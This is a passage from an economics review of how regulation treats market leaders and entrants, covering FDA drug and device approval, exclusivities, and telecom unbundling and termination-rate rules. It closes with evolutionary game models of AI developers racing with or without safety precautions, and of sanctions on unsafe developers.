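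Like Stern's sample, the 2010 drug sample contains only products that won approval. The 2004 analysis by Carpenter and colleagues covered 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including some that were not approved. Familiarity and early entry together explained up to 70% of large firms' faster approval, and familiarity alone explained 30% to 55%. Lobbying budgets and other signs of political influence had no consistent effect. However, information about unapproved drugs is often secret, so the part of the sample with full data on the firms contained fewer of them than the FDA's figures would suggest.

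These results weaken one common argument for regulatory capture. A regulator that favours no company can still approve an established firm's products faster, so faster approval does not show that the firm has influenced the regulator.

### Why drugs and devices differ

Stern explains the contrast by adding a delay to Carpenter's account, in which approval time depends on patient pressure, the firm's experience and similar factors. The delay affects the earliest entrants when the regulator does not know how to evaluate the product. Patient pressure shortens the pioneer's review, but if the delay is long enough, the pioneer still waits longer than later entrants, even though the regulator would like to approve it first.

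D should be small for drugs. Most drugs reach the body in one of a few ways, such as a pill or an injection, and firms normally test them in three phases of randomised trials. The FDA has regulated drugs for over a century, and the required contents of an application are well defined. Federal approval of devices began only in 1976, and devices range from heart valves to breast implants. Makers can legally support an application with many kinds of study, including some without a matched control group. Rules general enough to cover all devices give the maker of a new implant little guidance.

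Part of the contrast may come from how the drug and device studies define "first". The average drug applied when its disease group had almost 14 entrants, while the comparable figure for device product codes was about six. A drug for a disease with no treatment has patients waiting for it, but a defibrillator with a second electrode can be the first in its product code even though patients already have a similar device. Such a device would get little help from patient pressure, and a study that counted only devices for untreated conditions might find a smaller disadvantage for first entrants.

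### Relying on the pioneer's application

A later maker of a high-risk device benefits from knowing what satisfied the FDA, but it still needs its own premarket approval, with its own clinical evidence. Other parts of the law let later firms reuse much more of the first firm's work.

Makers of moderate-risk devices usually file a 510(k) application, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, reports that this route costs an average of $24 million and delays sales by ten months, compared with $75 million and a much longer delay for premarket approval. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms. The Institute of Medicine has criticised the 510(k) route because showing that a device resembles an older product is not enough to establish that it is safe.

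The FDA puts markedly novel devices in Class III, the high-risk class, unless the maker successfully petitions for a lower one, which has been possible since 1997. The agency may move a type of device to Class II after seeing how it performs in use, and later makers can then use the cheaper comparison. Based on the survey's averages, a pioneer that entered before the change would have spent $51 million more than a rival that entered after it.

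Makers of generic drugs rely on the pioneer more directly. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a generic maker can rely on the original maker's trials for safety and effectiveness if it shows that its product contains the same active ingredient and reaches the bloodstream in the same way. The legal scholar Lietzan estimates that the original application may cost more than $1 billion and the generic one no more than a few million. Without some protection, few firms would want to pay for the original trials.

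Competitors can therefore benefit from the pioneer's approval. In a separate analysis, Stern studied the votes of 1,545 outside experts who advised the FDA at 110 meetings on new products. Members with financial ties to industry were 18% more likely to vote for a new device, and those with ties to the applicant's competitors accounted for the pattern. Stern suggests that a vote for the pioneer helps the competitor's later product get approved. Another possible explanation is that people who are optimistic about medical technology both work with industry and vote for new devices. The evidence that the effect is stronger for early entrants is preliminary.

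### Exclusive rights as compensation

The Hatch-Waxman Act rewards the first company to bring a drug to market for the clinical trials that later entrants rely on. A drug with a new active ingredient receives five years of data exclusivity, during which the FDA generally may not accept a generic application that relies on the original trials. A generic maker that challenges a patent may apply after four years. A later law set a 12-year wait before the FDA can approve follow-on versions of biological medicines, which are made from living cells. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress* lists 16 exclusivities in total, including seven years for drugs that treat rare diseases.

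The law now determines much of a pioneer's lead over firms that only want to copy its drug. A generic maker could perhaps reproduce a pill within months, but it has to wait years to apply for approval. The five-year rule protects the pioneer's investment in evidence, but it does not stop a rival from developing a different drug for the same disease and running its own trials.

The Act also restores some of the patent time lost to trials and review. A patent runs for 20 years from filing. The extension generally equals half of the testing period plus the whole review period, up to five years, and cannot leave more than 14 years of patent life after approval. A drug that spent six years in trials and one year in review after its patent issued could gain four years. Because review time counts in full, each extra month of review adds a month to the pioneer's patent, within these limits.

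High-risk devices can receive the same patent extension as drugs in the United States, but it may be worth much less to their makers. A drug can still earn large sums when its patent expires, whereas a device often earns the most in its first few years, before newer designs replace it, so extra months of patent protection do not make up for a delayed launch.

The European Union offers patent extensions for medicines but not for devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, describes an economic model in which a three-year extension for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort for the EU market by 13.5%. The confidence interval of 12.8% to 14.1% reflects only variation within the model, and other assumptions could change the result considerably.

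The law even compensates the first laggard to challenge a drug patent. When a generic maker defeats a patent in court, other generic makers can benefit without paying for the lawsuit. Hatch-Waxman therefore gives the first challenger 180 days in which the FDA may not approve other generic versions that also depend on a challenge. Zhang and Zhao estimate that this exclusivity raises the share of patents that firms challenge by about four percentage points, and that extending it to two years would bring the share to 15.4%.

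Compensation can also exceed the cost it is meant to cover. Durvasula and Ouellette, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, find no evidence that growing portfolios of drug protection are associated with better drugs or rising research costs. If this protection does overcompensate, some drug pioneers gain more from the legal system around approval than they lose from approval itself, at the expense of later entrants and patients.

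### When the rules become lighter

Comparing pioneers with later entrants under the same rules can show who waits longer, but not how many firms the rules deter from entering. Rogers studied this deterrence by tracking device types after the FDA moved them to a lower class and comparing them with similar types that did not move. Some moved from Class III to Class II, which replaced premarket approval with the 510(k) comparison. Others moved from Class II to Class I, where most makers only have to register their facilities. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025), a revised version of the study, changes several of the estimates.

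| Effect of the move | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Class III to II: patents and device applications | up 200% | up 140% to 337% |
| Class III to II: firms applying for their first device | tenfold | up 600% |
| Class II to I: patents | up 50% | up 62% |
| Class II to I: new firms | up 200% | up 72% |

The large percentage increases in new firms are measured from a low base. A device type in Class III attracted about one new firm every ten years, so a 600% increase means about seven every ten years. In both versions, Rogers's preferred comparison found no statistically significant increase in patents after moves from Class II to Class I.

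Innovation rose most among small firms and those with little regulatory experience. Rogers concludes that knowledge of the approval process stays largely with the firms that acquire it. This can be true even though Stern finds that follow-on entrants benefit from the pioneer's case. A later applicant can see which kind of trial the FDA accepted for a certain stent, but skill in preparing applications and answering reviewers' questions stays with the staff who have done it before. An experienced laggard therefore gains more from the pioneer's work than a start-up does.

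Established companies also gained when device types moved from Class III to Class II, as the number of existing device makers entering a type for the first time rose fivefold. The 1994 reclassification of daily-wear soft contact lenses contributed to a patent worth $930 million and the rise of Acuvue, now the leading brand. That reclassification took almost a decade, which Rogers attributes largely to the FDA's reliance on manufacturers' proprietary data. Protecting a pioneer's data can therefore keep later entrants under the heavier Class III rules for longer.

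Serious injuries and deaths did not increase significantly after devices moved from Class III to Class II, and reports of them fell after moves from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes the fall to legal liability. Makers of Class II devices often had some protection from lawsuits because the FDA had cleared the devices, and they lost that defence in Class I. Safety improved mainly at larger firms, which have more to lose in court, whereas small firms can escape part of a large claim through bankruptcy.

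These findings apply to well-understood products. The FDA chose device types with relatively low risk for their class, and only 12 moves from Class III to Class II met Rogers's criteria. Reports of harm also depend on how diligently hospitals and manufacturers file them. Rogers finds that lighter rules can increase risk when a technology is young and its ways of failing are still unknown, as is the case for a pioneer. In *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017) found that shorter reviews of high-risk devices were correlated with reports of adverse events. The correlation does not prove that shorter reviews cause harm, but it is a reason not to count every month of review as a loss.

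### What testing is worth

A test can also help the firm that has to run it. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents between 2004 and 2013, when American rules were stricter than European ones. In the EU, private organisations certified that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it was effective, often from a large randomised trial.

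European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier, and 81% of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States. But American doctors had better evidence. Of the stents with FDA approval, 85% had a published trial, with 1,313 patients on average. Only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had one, and those trials averaged 280 patients. Recruiting the extra patients took about nine months, which comes to roughly $14 million at an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month.

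Grennan and Town could estimate the value of trial evidence because many stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran trials for the FDA. Over time, European doctors used these stents more, and their use became steadier from month to month. Stents without an American trial showed neither change. The added sales let makers recover part of the cost of the trial, so a leader with a good product may lose less from a testing rule than it would from the delay alone.

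Europe gained from American testing requirements without imposing them itself. In Grennan and Town's model, the benefit of the European market would fall by 6.4% if the United States required as little testing as the EU did. The model also suggests that Europe could raise the benefit by 3% to 7% by requiring more testing, and that the American rules were close to the best balance between information and delay.

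For American trials, makers chose the stents that looked better from the start. Grennan and Town argue that this does not explain the results, because doctors were initially just as uncertain about these stents as about the others. If doctors had understood the untested stents better, they would have learned less from a trial. The study covers only one product and does not fully model how testing costs affect firms' decisions to develop new stents. Because both regions required evidence of safety, it measures the value of additional evidence on effectiveness and offers little insight into removing safety tests.

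Closer monitoring after approval could reduce the delay without losing the information. Grennan and Town estimate a gain of 15% to 18% in the most favourable case, where doctors learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost. A pioneer would reach the market earlier, but its first customers would bear more of the risk while evidence accumulated.

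## Heavier rules for the dominant firm: evidence from telecoms

Drug and device law generally sets the same test for the first applicant as for the tenth, and the difference in burden comes from experience and timing. For decades, American and European telecom regulators deliberately put heavier duties on the company that dominated a telephone market than on the companies trying to catch up.

These telecom rules are competition rules, meant to lower prices and let rivals in, so they are intended to shrink the leader's advantage. Many also force the dominant company to rent its equipment to competitors, which a safety rule requiring it to test or document a product does not. Telecom evidence can therefore show whether a company invests less in staying ahead when it expects to lose part of its advantage, but not how much a safety test burdens a leader. The effect on investment also matters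 for AI rules that cover only the most capable developers.

The dominant company in these studies is usually the incumbent, the former national monopoly. It has the most customers but not always the best network.

### AT&T and its lightly regulated rivals

From 1980, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, sorted telephone companies into dominant and non-dominant carriers. AT&T, which had run most of the American telephone system, was dominant. It had to file its prices and terms publicly, often weeks before a change took effect and with data on its costs. During the 1980s the FCC excused long-distance rivals such as MCI and Sprint from filing. AT&T challenged the exemption in court, and in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC had no power to grant it. The rivals' filing burden was still light after the ruling, because they could file on one day's notice.

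The notice period also helped AT&T's rivals, who could read its new price plan before customers could buy it and have a matching offer ready the day it took effect.

The FCC stopped classifying AT&T as dominant in long distance in October 1995. AT&T's share of the market had fallen from about 90% in 1984 to less than 60%, and the FCC judged that rivals had enough spare capacity to take its customers if it raised prices. It is hard to say how much the unequal rules contributed to AT&T's loss of market share, because a 1984 antitrust settlement had also split AT&T from its local telephone companies, which then had to connect callers to every long-distance company on equal terms.

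### The duty to lease the network

The local companies were next to face special duties. They owned the local loop, the wire between each home and the nearest exchange, and a newcomer could hardly afford to duplicate that wire. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made them lease parts of their networks to competitors, which is known as unbundling. According to *Telecommunications Regulation* (Hausman and Sidak, 2014), the companies created by the AT&T split accepted this duty in exchange for permission to sell long-distance service.

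The FCC based the lease prices on estimated costs. Entrants could lease by the month, while the owner had already paid for its cables and could not undo that investment. Hausman and Sidak call this a "free option" for the entrant, which can wait to see whether a network succeeds before paying for any of it.

Suppose an incumbent can build a network for €100 million, and demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. Over the network's life, customers will pay €220 million if demand is strong and €40 million if it is weak, in today's money and after running costs. A regulator then lets rivals lease lines at cost. If demand is strong, they lease half the network for €50 million and take over the customers on that half. If demand is weak, they lease nothing.

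| | Profit if demand is strong | Profit if demand is weak | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to lease | €120 million | −€60 million | €30 million |
| Rivals lease half at cost | €60 million | −€60 million | €0 |
| Rivals lease half at a price that includes the risk | €90 million | −€60 million | €15 million |

Leasing at cost halves the incumbent's gain from success but leaves its loss from failure unchanged, so it has no reason to build. If competition also lowered the price customers pay, the incumbent would lose money on average by building.

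The last row shows a partial remedy. To break even on average, the whole network has to earn €160 million when demand is strong, so rivals should pay €80 million for half of it. The effect of a sharing duty therefore depends heavily on the price the regulator sets.

American fibre construction fits this reasoning. The FCC exempted new network investment from the leasing rules in 2003, and soon afterwards the two largest local telephone companies began building fibre networks to homes. In Australia, the incumbent Telstra refused to build a fibre network until the government guaranteed how it would regulate the network. But Hausman and Sidak, who wrote this account in 2007, have long criticised unbundling. American cable companies had also begun to sell telephone service over their own lines, which gave the telephone companies another reason to upgrade.

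After an appeals court struck down the rules, the FCC decided in 2005 to phase out its most extensive leasing duty. The two most prominent entrants in the local market, MCI and AT&T, then announced that they would leave it. Ten years earlier, the FCC had regulated AT&T as the dominant firm in long distance.

### Significant market power in Europe

In the EU, a company's duty to lease its lines depends on whether it has significant market power, defined since 2002 as a position strong enough to act largely independently of competitors and customers. A national regulator first uses a three-criteria test to decide whether a market needs special rules: barriers to entry are high and lasting, the market is not moving towards effective competition, and ordinary competition law cannot solve the problem. If all three hold, the regulator identifies any company with significant market power and chooses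 its duties, such as leasing lines at a regulated price or keeping separate accounts for its network. The regulator reviews the market every few years and lifts the duties if the company has lost that power.

This procedure measures market position, not technology. *Speeding Up the Internet* (Briglauer, Cambini and Grajek, 2018) reports that cable companies owned 43% of the EU's fibre-based lines at the end of 2014, slightly more than the telecom incumbents. The cable companies had no duty to lease out their lines.

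### How incumbents and entrants responded

*Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) provides the most detailed evidence on the European leasing duties. It covers more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries from 1997 to 2006. Grajek and Röller measured each operator's infrastructure by the value of its physical assets, and the strictness of regulation by an index with five components, such as whether entrants could lease the whole local loop or only the part of its capacity used for broadband.

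Regulation may reduce investment, but regulators may also open up a network because the incumbent has improved it. If they do, strict rules and high investment will appear together, and a simple comparison will hide any harm the rules do to investment. Grajek and Röller therefore used three linked equations, for the strictness of regulation, the incumbent's investment and the combined investment of all entrants.

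They also needed changes in regulation that had nothing to do with investment. They identified these using the governing parties' positions on markets and European integration, and the strictness of the rules in similar EU countries. For example, a government that favours European integration may adopt EU leasing rules sooner, whatever the state of its telephone network.

Without this correction, the estimates show no significant effect of regulation on investment, but the corrected estimates show opposite effects for incumbents and entrants. The table shows the estimated change in infrastructure when the index rises by 0.5, about as much as it rose in the older member states between 1997 and 2002.

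| | Incumbent | All entrants together |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | −49% | +60% |
| Long run | −72% | +73% |
| Long run, including their responses to each other | −47% | +96% |
| The same, with logarithms converted exactly | −37% | about +160% |

The estimated loss for incumbents is smaller when the equations include their responses to entrants, because incumbents invested more when entrants did. The last row corrects an approximation by Grajek and Röller, who read changes in logarithms as percentages. This is accurate only for small changes. A fall of 0.47 in the natural logarithm is a fall of 37% rather than 47%.

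Grajek and Röller estimate that regulation reduced the EU's infrastructure stock by €16.4 billion, or almost 23%. With exact percentages and the same average firm sizes, the net loss would be about €3 billion, because the entrants' gains would nearly offset the incumbents' losses. The evidence that the duties discouraged incumbents from investing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reduced investment overall.

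As the rules became stricter, entrants as a group invested more, but the average entrant invested less. The estimate for the average entrant is significant only at the 10% level. More companies entered the market, but each relied more on leased lines.

Regulators also tended to make access easier for rivals when an incumbent's network grew, but they did not react when entrants' networks grew. Grajek and Röller estimate that doubling the incumbent's infrastructure would raise the index by about 0.11 in the first year. An incumbent that foresees this has a reason to invest less even before any duty applies, and a regulator may struggle to make a credible promise to leave a successful network alone.

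Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, funded the study and supported its data collection. The results rest on only 110 observations, each covering one country in one year, and the outside factors predict incumbents' infrastructure poorly. Because physical assets include land and buildings, an incumbent that sold its offices would appear to have cut its network. Grajek and Röller did not study prices, so customers may have gained from the duties even where investment fell.

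### Fibre, and studies that find little harm

Briglauer and colleagues avoided the problem with asset values by counting fibre lines in 27 EU countries over roughly the decade to 2014. When the regulated price of leasing old copper lines rose by 1%, incumbents' fibre lines increased by 8.4% to 10.6%. Most incumbents started with almost no fibre, so a large percentage increase could mean few new lines; 10% of 1,000 lines is only 100. Requiring incumbents to lease out their new fibre as well removed most of their incentive to build it.

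Neither rule had a detectable effect on the cable companies. The regulated company slowed down and its unregulated rival did not, as people who say regulation punishes leaders would predict. But in many places the cable company was already ahead in technology, so the duties could widen its lead.

Piselli and Scaglioni (2014), in *Regulation Performance and Investment in Telecommunications in the European Union*, reached a more favourable conclusion about regulation. They compared incumbents that were subject to particular rules with those that were not, across 16 EU countries between 1997 and 2011. Over the whole period, companies in regulated countries did not have lower revenue or investment, and their investment rose more strongly with market share. The 2002 framework weakened the link between market share and investment only slightly.

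This result is harder to attribute to the rules. Piselli and Scaglioni suggest that regulated countries had better economic conditions and institutions, which could have kept investment high despite the duties. Their finding makes a collapse in investment unlikely, but it does not show what the same companies would have invested without regulation.

Briglauer and colleagues cite two national studies with positive findings. In the United Kingdom, internet service improved where entrants leased local loops. In France, cities with such entrants got more fibre. Both studies compared places under the same national rules, so they show the effect of more competitors rather than of stricter leasing terms.

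The two groups of findings can both be right. An incumbent that earns well from copper may be slow to replace it, since the new network would take customers from the old one. Waiting becomes more expensive if an entrant could lease the line and upgrade it first. Competition can therefore speed up an upgrade even though a low lease price reduces the profit from it. Grajek and Röller's estimates account for this effect, since incumbents invested more when entrants did, but in their data the direct loss was larger than the gain from competition.

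### Lease first, build later

Supporters of leasing duties answered the investment problem with a theory they called the ladder of investment. A newcomer with no customers cannot justify digging up streets to lay its own lines. It might start by reselling the incumbent's service, then lease lines and install some of its own equipment, and finally build a network once it has enough customers and knows where demand is. The regulator would raise the lease price over time to push the newcomer to the next step. If this worked, leasing duties would reduce the incumbent's investment but lead to a second network.

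Entrants climbed only part of the ladder. Briglauer and colleagues cite evidence that some moved from leasing a finished broadband connection to leasing the bare line, which requires them to supply more of their own equipment. But the duties did not produce the competition between separate networks that their designers had intended. The ladder had guided policy since 2002, but the European Commission's 2016 review of telecom law no longer mentioned it.

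Grajek and Röller found that the average entrant invested less, which supports the same conclusion. Cheap access helps a laggard sell a similar service but reduces its reason to develop its own technology. A rule that makes the leader share its work can therefore bring rivals closer without enabling any of them to overtake it.

### Higher call charges for entrants

Many European mobile regulators helped small or late entrants more directly, by letting them charge higher termination rates than the large operators. A termination rate is the fee the caller's network usually pays the recipient's network for completing a call. If two networks exchange 100 million minutes in each direction, and the entrant charges six cents a minute while the incumbent charges four, the entrant receives €2 million more than it pays.

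*Did Asymmetric Mobile Termination Rates Help Entrants Gain Market Share?* (Sidak, Vassallo and Sabetti, 2017) compared 16 entrants that could charge higher termination rates than incumbents with 18 that could not. Most entered between 1998 and 2003, and the comparison follows each for about nine years. The higher rates had no significant effect on entrants' eventual market share. Entrants did better in markets that had been highly concentrated before they arrived, perhaps because they faced fewer rivals.

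Regulators might have mainly helped entrants that were likely to struggle, which would make the policy look worse than it was. To account for this, Sidak and colleagues used EU membership to predict which entrants would receive higher rates. This works only if membership affects an entrant's market share solely through those rates, which is doubtful because EU countries share many other telecom rules.

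The estimate is also very imprecise. It implies that an entrant allowed to charge 40% more than the incumbent would lose about four percentage points of market share, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 12. The European Commission considers a share of 15% to 20% enough for an efficient mobile operator, so a 12-point gain would have been a great success. In the abstract of a 2015 draft, Sidak and colleagues nevertheless presented the four-point loss as a finding.

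That draft names no funder, but Sidak had a professional connection to the dispute. *Competition in Colombian Telecommunications* (Sidak, 2016) argued for ending asymmetric termination rates in Colombia. The article was based on a report requested by América Móvil, the telecom group that owns Claro, the country's largest mobile operator. Two of Claro's rivals, Telefónica and Tigo, had sponsored the study that the report criticized.

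An earlier study of 44 European operators from 2002 to 2007, *How Does European Termination Rate Regulation Impact Mobile Operator Performance?* (Benzoni, Vuong and Baranes, 2011), found that the policy worked. A 1% rise in the study's index of an entrant's advantage was associated with a 0.47% rise in the entrant's market share, while the incumbent's profit margin fell as its disadvantage grew. Entrants' profits did not rise directly, which suggests they spent the extra income on winning customers.

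However, their index is seriously flawed because it combines the difference in termination rates with the operators' market shares, so an entrant that gains customers for any reason can also appear to receive more help. Benzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the index can rise in this way. Neither study settles whether the higher rates helped entrants grow.

Incumbents may also have passed some of the burden on to customers. A 2011 study that Sidak and colleagues cite found that when regulators cut a mobile operator's termination rate by 10%, its retail prices rose by 5%. A 2015 update by the same researchers found no significant effect.

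### Europe's partial turn to symmetric duties

The European Commission turned against unequal termination rates in 2009, recommending the same cost-based rate for every operator and higher rates for a new entrant for at most four years. An entrant that expects to lose its advantage if it grows or becomes efficient has less reason to do either, much like a French firm just below 50 employees has less reason to grow. By 2013, every country in Sidak and colleagues' data that had unequal rates had made them equal.

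Leasing duties have changed less. The Commission proposed a new telecom law, the Digital Networks Act, on 21 January 2026 (De Luca, 2026, European Parliament research service). Some in the industry had wanted the EU to drop the significant market power rules and rely on competition law and duties that apply to every network owner. According to Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act*, the Commission kept most of the existing system.

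According to Cullen International's *The DNA explained no major overhaul of SMP access rules* (2026), the three-criteria test would remain, but regulators would have to try lighter duties before more intrusive ones. Rivals would usually gain access through a wholesale product standardised across the EU. The proposal also makes more room for symmetric duties. Wired-Gov's *EU Commission Announces Digital Networks Act Proposal* reports that regulators could require any owner of a local fibre network to open it where it forms a bottleneck, whether or not the owner is the national incumbent.

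The Digital Networks Act was still under negotiation in late October 2026. A draft report by the European Parliament's lead negotiator was nearing the stage at which committee members propose amendments, according to Loi (2026) in *The Digital Networks Act’s Wrong Turn*, published by a technology industry group that opposes the draft. The draft would create a new asymmetric category for companies that deliver at least 2% of the internet traffic reaching EU users, and could lead to them paying telecom operators. The smaller network operators have formed a lobby to keep regulated access to other companies' networks, according to Telecompaper's *Altnets form DNA Europe lobby group to preserve wholesale network access*.

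## Evolutionary models of a race between safe and unsafe developers

None of the telecom studies measured whether firms take risks to get ahead. Formal models can isolate that choice. In one family, all developers start at the same point and choose only whether to take safety precautions, so any later lead results from that choice.

These models use evolutionary game theory. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces the method to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who used it in 1973 to analyse contests between animals. Each member of a population follows a strategy, sometimes compares its earnings with another member's, and tends to copy the other's strategy if it earns more. Strategies that earn more therefore tend to spread without anyone having to work out the best move in advance. A strategy's earnings depend on how many others use it, so one that does well when rare may do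 badly once common.

Copying involves chance. The probability that one developer copies another is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d))

where d is the other developer's advantage in earnings and β measures how strongly earnings influence the decision. If β is 0.1 and the other developer earns 10 more, the probability is 73%. If both earn the same, it is 50%. Occasionally a developer also tries a strategy at random, which lets a strategy return after it has died out.

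### The race step by step

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used this method to model a race for supremacy in a field of AI. Pairs of developers from a population of 100 compete over many rounds. A safe developer takes precautions in every round, and an unsafe developer never does.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| b | benefit from selling intermediate products, which the two developers share each round | 4 |
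| c | cost of precautions per round | 1 |
| s | speed of an unsafe developer, when a safe one moves at speed 1 | 1.5 |
| B | prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| W | average number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish | 100 |
| p | probability that an unsafe developer has a disaster and loses everything it earned | varies |

The developers share b in proportion to their speed. The next table shows what a developer earns in one round, excluding the prize and the risk of disaster.

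| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

An unsafe developer earns more in a single round whatever its rival does. It also finishes in W/s rounds, or about 67, compared with 100 for a safe developer, and takes the whole prize if its rival is safe. Two developers of the same type finish together and split the prize.

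Han and colleagues measure success by average earnings per round over the whole race:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | B/(2W) + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − p) × (sB/W + 2.4) = (1 − p) × 152.4 | (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + 2) = (1 − p) × 77 |

The prize accounts for nearly all of these amounts except the 0.6, which is all that a safe developer gets when it loses.

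### Three levels of risk

Han and colleagues define social welfare as the developers' average earnings. By this measure, safe development is better for society if two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. When the prize is so large that the round payoffs hardly matter, this means

B/(2W) > (1 − p) × sB/(2W), or p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safe development spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, a strategy is more likely than its competitor to take over if it earns more on average against an even mix of the two. Safe development meets this condition if

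B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the two lines are at 0.33 and 0.78. Including the round payoffs barely moves them, to 0.34 and 0.77. They divide races into three groups:

| Risk of disaster | Better for the developers as a group | More likely to spread | Name in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation zone |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma zone |
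| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe | Compliance zone |

At a risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 30.8 each. But if only one is unsafe, it earns 61 and its safe rival earns 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulation can improve the outcome only in this middle range.

At a risk of 0.9, an unsafe developer earns only 15.2 against a safe rival, so nobody in a safe population gains by dropping precautions. However, a safe developer in an unsafe population earns 0.6 while the others earn 7.7. Safe development is more likely to take over than unsafe development, but an industry that starts out unsafe may stay that way for a long time. A rule that gets developers to switch together could therefore be useful even at risks above 0.78. Han and colleagues accept that encouragement may speed up the change to safe development at those risks.

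More competitors widen the middle range. With N developers in each race, the upper line becomes

1 − 1 ÷ (N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

For five developers and s = 1.5, it rises from 0.78 to 0.94. One unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The lower line stays at 0.33.

### Why unsafe development can look better for society

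The claim that some races are better without precautions depends heavily on Han and colleagues' choice to count earnings per round. Two unsafe developers split the same 10,000 as two safe ones and may lose it in a disaster. At low risk, they do better only because they finish a third sooner, in 67 rounds. That measure makes sense if another equally valuable race begins as soon as one ends, or if society gains a great deal from having the technology that much sooner.

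If the prize is available only once and its date matters little, total earnings are a better measure. Two safe developers then earn 5,100 each over the race, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p) × 5,133 each. Safe development is better at any risk above about 0.7%, so the innovation zone almost disappears. The upper line moves to about 0.67 for any value of s, because any speed advantage wins the race.

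The welfare measure also leaves out everyone except the developers. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also harms the safe rival, and the lines for a short race stayed the same, because a losing rival has almost nothing to lose. Harm to the public would make a difference. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders k times the developer's share of the prize. The lower line then becomes

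(1 − 1/s) ÷ (1 + k)

If the harm to outsiders is nine times the harm to the developer, the risk threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.033. For a technology that could hurt many people, the model therefore gives little support for accepting a 20% chance of disaster in exchange for speed.

### A race with a distant finish

The results change when the prize is so far away that developers care mainly about what they earn each round. Han and colleagues model this as a race of a million rounds, in which the prize adds at most 0.015 per round. Two safe developers then earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − p) each, where p is the risk, so the safe pair earns more when p is above 0.5.

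A third strategy is to be conditionally safe, which means taking precautions in the first round and then copying the rival's previous move. In the short race, a conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round, never catches up and loses the whole prize. In the long race, half a step makes almost no difference, and conditionally safe developers tend to displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 0.25. When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are therefore more careful than is good for their own earnings, and Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking.

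This recommendation depends on a questionable assumption in the model's payoffs, that a conditionally safe developer bears no risk of disaster while it copies an unsafe rival. If it bore the same risk as the rival, it would have the advantage only above 0.5, and there would be no excess caution to correct.

Monitoring also matters more in the long race. The model includes a chance that someone discovers an unsafe developer, which then loses its earnings for that round. This can deter a developer that depends on its current sales, but the loss is trivial for one that expects 150 a round from the prize. Similarly, banning a product from sale for a few months might have little effect on a company that expects to win the race a year later.

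### Sanctions that slow the unsafe developer

In a short race, a sanction has to affect who wins or how soon. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a developer that always takes precautions and punishes rivals that do not, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Punishment slows the rival from the next round onwards, but it also slows the punisher. The other values are the same as in the main example, with β at 0.01.

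| Cut in unsafe developer's speed | Cost to punisher's speed | Resulting speeds (unsafe, punisher) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 and 1 | Unsafe developer |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | Unsafe developer, later |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.7 | Punisher |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 and −0.5 | Nobody |

When the cut and the cost are equal, the punisher can never catch up. The sanction can still discourage unsafe development, because a slower win brings in less per round. If the unsafe developer needs r rounds to win, the punishing strategy is more likely to spread than the unsafe one when

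p > 1 − 1 ÷ (s + 2W/r)

The published version of this formula has 2Wr where the derivation gives 2W/r. With equal cuts of 0.5, the line falls from 0.78 to about 0.72, and with cuts of 1.125 it falls to 0.56. Cuts of 1.5 stop both developers, which lowers the line to 0.33 and removes the dilemma. Han and colleagues point out that a punishment this harmful to the punisher would rarely work in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. It works here because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival would have lost anyway, so it gives up little by stopping. If only total earnings count, however, a delayed win is worth as much as an early one, and equal cuts have no effect until they stop the race.

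Over-regulation, meaning sanctions on risky development that would have made society better off, arises when sanctions slow the punisher a little and the unsafe developer a lot. If they reduce the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the unsafe developer's by 1, the punisher takes the lead after three rounds of sanctions and wins the prize. Punishers then do better than unsafe developers at any level of risk. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers would earn 69.3 each and two safe ones 51, so a complete switch to safe development would reduce earnings by 26%. Above a risk of 0.78, safe development already prevails without sanctions, so they don't change the outcome.

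With the same payoffs and a risk of 0.6, a fine would have to be about 20 per round to remove an unsafe developer's advantage over safe ones. Over the 67 rounds of the unsafe developer's race, that comes to about 1,340, or 13% of the prize, assuming that the authorities always catch the developer and can collect even after a disaster. If they caught it a quarter of the time, the total fine would have to exceed half the prize.

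### Rewards for safe developers

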